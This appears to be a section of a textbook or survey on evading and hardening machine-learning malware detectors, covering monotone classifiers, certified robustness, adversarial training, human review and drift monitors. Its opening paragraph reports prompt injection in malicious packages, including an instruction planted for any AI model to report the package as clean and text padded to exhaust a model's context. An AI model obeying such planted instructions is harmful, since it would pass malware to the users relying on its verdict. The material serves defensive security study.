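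ESET also mentions similar attempts in malicious software packages. In one, the attackers planted an instruction for any AI model reading the file to report the package as clean. In another, they filled a file with repeated text, apparently to use up the amount of text a model can read at once.

These attacks target general-purpose language models that follow instructions, not classifiers trained to separate malware from harmless files. Security researchers call them *prompt injection*, because the attacker hides instructions in material the model is analysing. An attacker who tells the model to report a package as clean is trying to cause a false negative. A refusal gives no label, so its effect depends on the rest of the system. If the system lets through any file the model doesn't flag, a refusal works as well as a false negative. If it sends unanswered files to a human analyst, the comment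 could draw attention to malware that might otherwise go unnoticed.

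## Defences that do not depend on the type of model

A defence succeeds when the cheapest evasion costs an attacker more than it earns. Defenders can work towards this by changing one kind of model, as with evenly spread weights, robust tree splits and adversarial training. They can also restrict how any model uses its features, or change the system around the model, such as how it gets new labels and what outsiders learn from its verdicts. These measures may also expose users to more errors and give analysts more files to check.

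### When added content can't lower the score

In a *monotone classifier*, adding or increasing a feature never lowers the harm score. Formally, if $x'_i\ge x_i$ for every feature $i$, then $f(x')\ge f(x)$. An attacker who can only add content therefore can't get a malicious file past a monotone classifier that already catches it.

Suppose two Android malware detectors use the same four features and label an app harmful if it scores at least 2:

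| Feature | Ordinary weight | Monotone weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | 3 | 3 |
| Downloads code after installation | 2 | 2 |
| Shows a map | −2 | 0 |
| Has a settings screen | −1.5 | 0 |

A malicious app that sends texts and downloads code scores 5 on both detectors. If the attacker adds a map and a settings screen, the score falls to 1.5 on the ordinary detector, which lets the app through, but stays at 5 on the monotone detector.

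This protection can cause false alarms. A taxi app that sends texts, shows a map and has a settings screen scores −0.5 on the ordinary detector but 3 on the monotone one, which wrongly flags it. Raising the monotone threshold to 3.5 clears the taxi app, but the detector then misses malware that only sends texts. Changing the weights would not help. The taxi app has every feature of that malware and two more, so any monotone classifier must give it at least as high a score.

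According to Herzog and colleagues, Incer and colleagues reported in 2018 that making a malware detector monotone lowered its detection rate by about 13%, and regarded this as the cost of security. Herzog and colleagues measured the cost themselves on apps from Google Play. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on the 30 months up to the end of 2024. In the attacked version, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector added code from harmless apps to every malicious app, and the altered apps could enter the monthly updates. The table gives F1 scores:

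| Type of model | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Monotone, attacked or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 0.0% | 23.6% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 9.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 17.4% | 13.1% |
| MalSets design | 48.1% | 36.7% | 38.4% |

No attack got an app past a monotone detector that had caught the original. The neural network lost the most accuracy, 64.9% of its F1 score, when Herzog and colleagues allowed no negative weights in any layer. It did worse without an attack than the ordinary network did under attack. When they restricted only the last layer, the network's score fell to 17.5%, and the attack still succeeded every time because the earlier layers could turn added features into lower values.

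MalSets, their own design, loses less. A text encoder turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, and a small network processes each list separately. The detector then keeps only the largest value in each position across all the lists. If the permission to send texts produces 0.9 in one position, adding a hundred harmless features that each produce 0.1 there leaves it at 0.9. Only the final step, which adds up these values, needs non-negative weights.

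The encoder also lets MalSets read features that first appeared after training, which made up 85% of the distinct features in the test period. Reading more features reduces the taxi-app problem, because malware is then less likely to look like part of a harmless app. Herzog and colleagues report that 32% of malware looks that way when the detector reads 10,000 selected features, and 3% when it reads every feature.

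This protection assumes that the attacker only adds to an app. Herzog and colleagues left out attacks that remove or disguise malicious features, and they calculated the effect of added code on each app's features without rebuilding the apps. The guarantee also covers only malware that the detector catches before the attacker changes it. Even the ordinary version of their design had an F1 score below 50% on this difficult test.

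### A guarantee for Windows malware

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz extended the idea to Windows programs in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025). Their guarantee covers a list $M$ of changes that an attacker can make. If the detector labels a program malicious, it must give the same label to every version that the attacker can produce with any number of changes from $M$.

For this, it is enough that no change in $M$ lowers any feature and that the classifier is monotone. The first condition rules out many common features. For example, if zeros make up 1,000 of a program's 10,000 bytes, an attacker can reduce their share from 10% to 5% by appending 10,000 other bytes. The number of zeros would not fall, so a detector could safely use the number instead of the share.

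Gimenez and colleagues hand-picked 40 features whose values are hard to reduce without the program's source code. They include the number of sections in the file, the number of functions it imports, and signs of tampering such as a missing signature. The guarantee covers changes that add to a finished program, such as extra sections or imports. It doesn't cover an attacker who can rewrite the program to import fewer functions. The malware's author has the source code to do this, though people who buy the malware may not.

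To test the detectors, they ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught, with a limit of one minute per attack. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, as in the tests of Treant:

| Model | Features | AUC | Programs that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Boosted trees | 40 chosen | 92.3% | 99.0% |
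| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen | 76.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen | 94.6% | 98.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of features. A monotone model gave no protection with the EMBER features, because the attacks could lower some of them. With the 40 chosen features, even ordinary models resisted nearly every attack. Making the boosted trees monotone stopped the remaining 1% of attacks but cut the AUC by 16 percentage points. Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest the best compromise, although it has no guarantee and might fail against a stronger attack.

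The paper doesn't give a false-positive rate for the certified detector, so the detector's practical value is hard to judge. A detector with an AUC of 76.2% could detect anywhere from none to about 77% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate. The guarantee holds at any threshold, but a detector that labelled every program harmless would also satisfy it.

They also proved that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one that uses suitably transformed features. The proof builds those features from the robust detector's own scores, so it doesn't help anyone find a robust detector. A second method, ERDALT, is meant to learn the transformation from examples of attacks. For instance, if attackers replace one system function with an equivalent one, ERDALT can learn to count the two together, so the swap doesn't change the total. It reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted attacks on 96.0% of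 programs. Ordinary adversarial training did about as well. ERDALT can guarantee robustness only if its training examples cover every effect an attacker's changes can have on the features.

### Training on changes that no real file could contain

Generating working malicious files for adversarial training is slow, so researchers often alter feature lists instead. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this faster method protects against real malicious files, using radial-basis support vector machines that detect malicious PDFs.

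They hardened each detector with repeated rounds of adversarial training. In one version the examples came from the genetic search that Xu and colleagues had used to produce working PDFs. In another, a simulated attacker changed the feature lists directly. Tong and colleagues then ran the genetic search on 100 other malicious PDFs and counted how many failed to evade each detector:

| Detector | No hardening | Altered lists | Altered lists, essential features fixed | Working files |
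|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (6,087 structural features) | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost (961 structural features) | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFrate copy, numerical features | 2% | 100% | not tested | 96% |
| PDFrate copy, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Xu and colleagues, who called SL2013 Hidost, had reported that every file evaded it. Tong and colleagues traced the difference in results to a bug in the attack software, which had been scoring the wrong feature lists.

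Training on altered lists worked well for detectors that read a PDF's content, but left large gaps in those that read its structure. This is probably because the simulated attacker could delete anything, including the script that made the PDF malicious, so the detector learned to catch files that no attacker would send.

The remedy was to identify *conserved features*, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the attack, and to forbid the simulated attacker from changing them. SL2013 had eight, including the one that marks a script set to run when the PDF opens. Tong and colleagues found them by examining what the malicious files needed to work. A standard statistical method for picking the eight most useful features found only three of them, since a feature can be common in malware just because malware authors haven't bothered to change it. For example, many malicious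 PDFs have no listed author, but adding one is easy.

Conserved features alone make a poor detector. A version of SL2013 that used only the eight conserved features stopped every attack by the genetic search, but it missed 11% of unaltered malware at a false-positive rate of 4%.

Training on working files looks best for SL2013 in the table, but it protected mainly against the attack used in training. Tong and colleagues also tried MalGAN, an attack that uses a neural network to choose harmless features to add. They ran it on feature lists, reasoning that the matching objects would be easy to add to a PDF. Most of the detectors hardened on working files missed every MalGAN attack, while those trained with conserved features caught them all. In another test, they disguised keywords in the PDFs by writing them as character codes. The PDFrate copy with numerical features caught only about 30%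 of the disguised PDFs when hardened on working files, while the versions trained on altered lists caught 98% to 100%.

One attack remained difficult for the structural detectors. It hid malicious code inside harmless PDFs, in places those detectors didn't check. Tong and colleagues concluded that such detectors may be inherently difficult to harden.

The added robustness again has drawbacks. Training on altered lists left the AUC at about 99% or higher, but noticeably reduced detection at false-positive rates below about 1%, where real scanners have to operate. Holding the conserved features fixed recovered much of this loss. Training on working files barely reduced accuracy, but took ten rounds of a search that has to run every candidate file.

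*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) examines the same question for text classification, botnet detection and malware. It finds that training on unrealistic examples, which are easy to produce, can protect against realistic attacks, which are harder to produce, but only under specific conditions. This agrees with the PDF results, where altered lists were enough for one set of features but not for another, and with the later test on Windows programs, where training on altered pixels barely reduced the success of attacks that used working files.

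The 2022 study covers more fields and treats unrealistic examples as a possible substitute for realistic ones. Tong and colleagues studied only PDFs, but they also tested attacks that the detectors had not been trained on. They found that training on unrealistic examples, which are easier to make, could protect a detector better than training on working files generated by a single attack. A defender therefore has to test a hardening method against several real attacks rather than judge it by how realistic its training examples are.

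Both methods depend on knowing what the attacker can do. Li and colleagues concluded in their 2021 survey of malware detection that effective defences often need this knowledge, and that adversarial training works only as well as the defender's ability to find the strongest attack. They found no defence that worked against every attack.

### Retraining and late labels

A defender who can't predict the next attack can retrain the classifier on past evasions. This makes attacking harder because each evasion eventually stops working and the attacker has to find another. Retraining worked well against the "good words" that Lowd and Meek added to spam, but results were more mixed in the newer Android experiment.

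When altered apps never entered the training data, the attacker with full knowledge evaded most of the ordinary detectors nearly every time. When altered apps could enter the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 96.5% to 24.5% against the non-monotone version of MalSets and from 100% to 55.4% against the plain neural network. Against boosted trees, it fell only to 80.7%. Drebin, the linear detector, did not improve, although it also received new labels every month.

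This experiment favoured the defender in two ways. The attacker altered every malicious app, so examples of the attack were easy to find, and analysts labelled the selected apps correctly every month. In practice, labels often come from other antivirus products, which can miss a malicious file at first, as Joyce and colleagues found. Retraining on those early labels would make a detector worse, because it would learn that the evading files were harmless. Waiting for better labels avoids this mistake but gives the attacker more time. If labels take a month to settle and the vendor retrains monthly, a successful evasion can keep working for up to two months.

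### Human review

A defender can send uncertain cases to people, which stops attacks that only just get under the threshold. The main drawback is the labour this takes. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied passed 9,000 cases to experts in one month. At five minutes each, those cases would take 750 hours, or nearly five people working full time.

An attacker can overload the reviewers by sending junk that scores close to the threshold. Producing this junk probably takes much less work than reviewing it. If the team can check 9,000 cases a month and already receives that many, an attacker who adds another 9,000 leaves half the queue unchecked. The defender then has to let unchecked inputs through, which helps the attacker, or block them all, which hurts legitimate users.

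An attacker can also avoid review by making the detector more confident in its mistake. Herzog and colleagues tested this by having the attacker add code to an app until the detector labelled it harmless with enough confidence to keep it out of the 400 apps chosen for labelling. This lowered the F1 score of the non-monotone MalSets design from 36.7% to 30.3% and that of boosted trees from 9.1% to 5.4%. Not every detector did worse, and one that learned its decisions by trial and error did slightly better. Checking some confidently labelled inputs at random would make this tactic less reliable, but would leave less time for the uncertain cases.

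### Layers with the same blind spots

A second detector doesn't make evasion much harder if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The PDF attack by Xu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often that happens. For about 78% of their malicious files, a version made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate, so a system that used both would have failed on at least that share. The bug that Tong and colleagues found may have inflated this number, but an attacker who targeted both detectors could also have evaded them with more of the files.

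False positives also add up across layers. If each of four layers independently blocks 0.1% of legitimate mail, together they block about 0.4%. Little research has been done on how whole systems behave under attack. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* points out that the vast majority of work on adversarial examples studies neural networks outside any larger product.

### Giving attackers less to learn from

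A defender can make each query less useful to an attacker by withholding scores or delaying verdicts. Hiding scores has little effect on ordinary users, but it is a weak defence by itself, since the Android attacks designed to follow scores still succeeded on more than half of the apps when scores were hidden.

Delaying verdicts slows an attacker who needs each answer before choosing the next query. With verdicts a day apart, the 7.4 queries that McFadden and colleagues' attack used on average would take about a week. But an attacker can shorten the wait by testing many versions at once. Many filters also can't delay their verdicts. A bank has to approve or refuse a payment promptly, and a spammer with an account on the system can see whether a test message arrives.

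Query limits make it more expensive for attackers to search for ways past a classifier. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed 3,083 queries to find good words against naive Bayes, so a limit of 50 per account would require 62 accounts. At a dollar per account, this adds $62 to the cost of a campaign, which is trivial if the campaign delivers millions of emails. A defender can also look for similar messages sent from different accounts, but flagging them would hurt legitimate senders of newsletters and receipts. Neither measure stops an attacker who trains a surrogate model or buys a copy of the product to test privately.

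Keeping the features secret may help against surrogates. Li and colleagues concluded that knowing the defender's features is critical to transferring an attack, and suggested choosing features partly at random. In the PDFrate experiments, knowing the features also accounted for most of the drop in scores.

### Monitors that watch for a change in scores

A *drift monitor* compares a detector's recent scores with earlier ones and raises an alarm if they have changed. One common measure, the population stability index, divides the scores into ranges and computes

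$$\text{PSI}=\sum_b (c_b-r_b)\ln\frac{c_b}{r_b}$$

where $r_b$ is the share of earlier scores in range $b$ and $c_b$ is the share of recent ones. If 10% of scores used to be low and 20% are low now, with the rest high in both cases, the index is 0.08.

Acharya and Zhang (2026) tested whether an attacker could evade a malware detector without setting off such a monitor. In the attacks described earlier that did not set off the monitor, the detector labelled only about 3% of the altered malware "harmless", including malware it would have missed anyway. Allowing each feature to move by 0.1 standard deviations instead of 0.005 raised the share to 72%, but it also raised the average index from 0.10 to 0.51. A version of the attack that penalised moving far from the original features kept the index below 0.1 but never got more than 3.5% of the malware past the detector.

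The experiment made monitoring easier than it would be in practice, so the result favours the defender less than it seems to. The attacker knew the whole model and changed only feature lists, so the results don't show what working malware could achieve. More importantly, the monitor compared altered malware with unaltered malware. A real monitor usually sees all files together, because separating out the malware would require labels that the defender lacks.

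Mixing altered malware with other files hides most of the change in scores. The study's other measure is the largest difference in the share of files below any given score. If altered malware makes up 0.1% of all files, even a perfect attack can't move this measure by more than 0.001. The study's monitor raised no alarm at 0.018, and ordinary changes in traffic could easily move the measure by more than 0.001. A defender can monitor smaller groups, such as files from a single sender, where an attack would stand out more. But scores in small groups vary more by chance, so analysts would have more false alarms to investigate.
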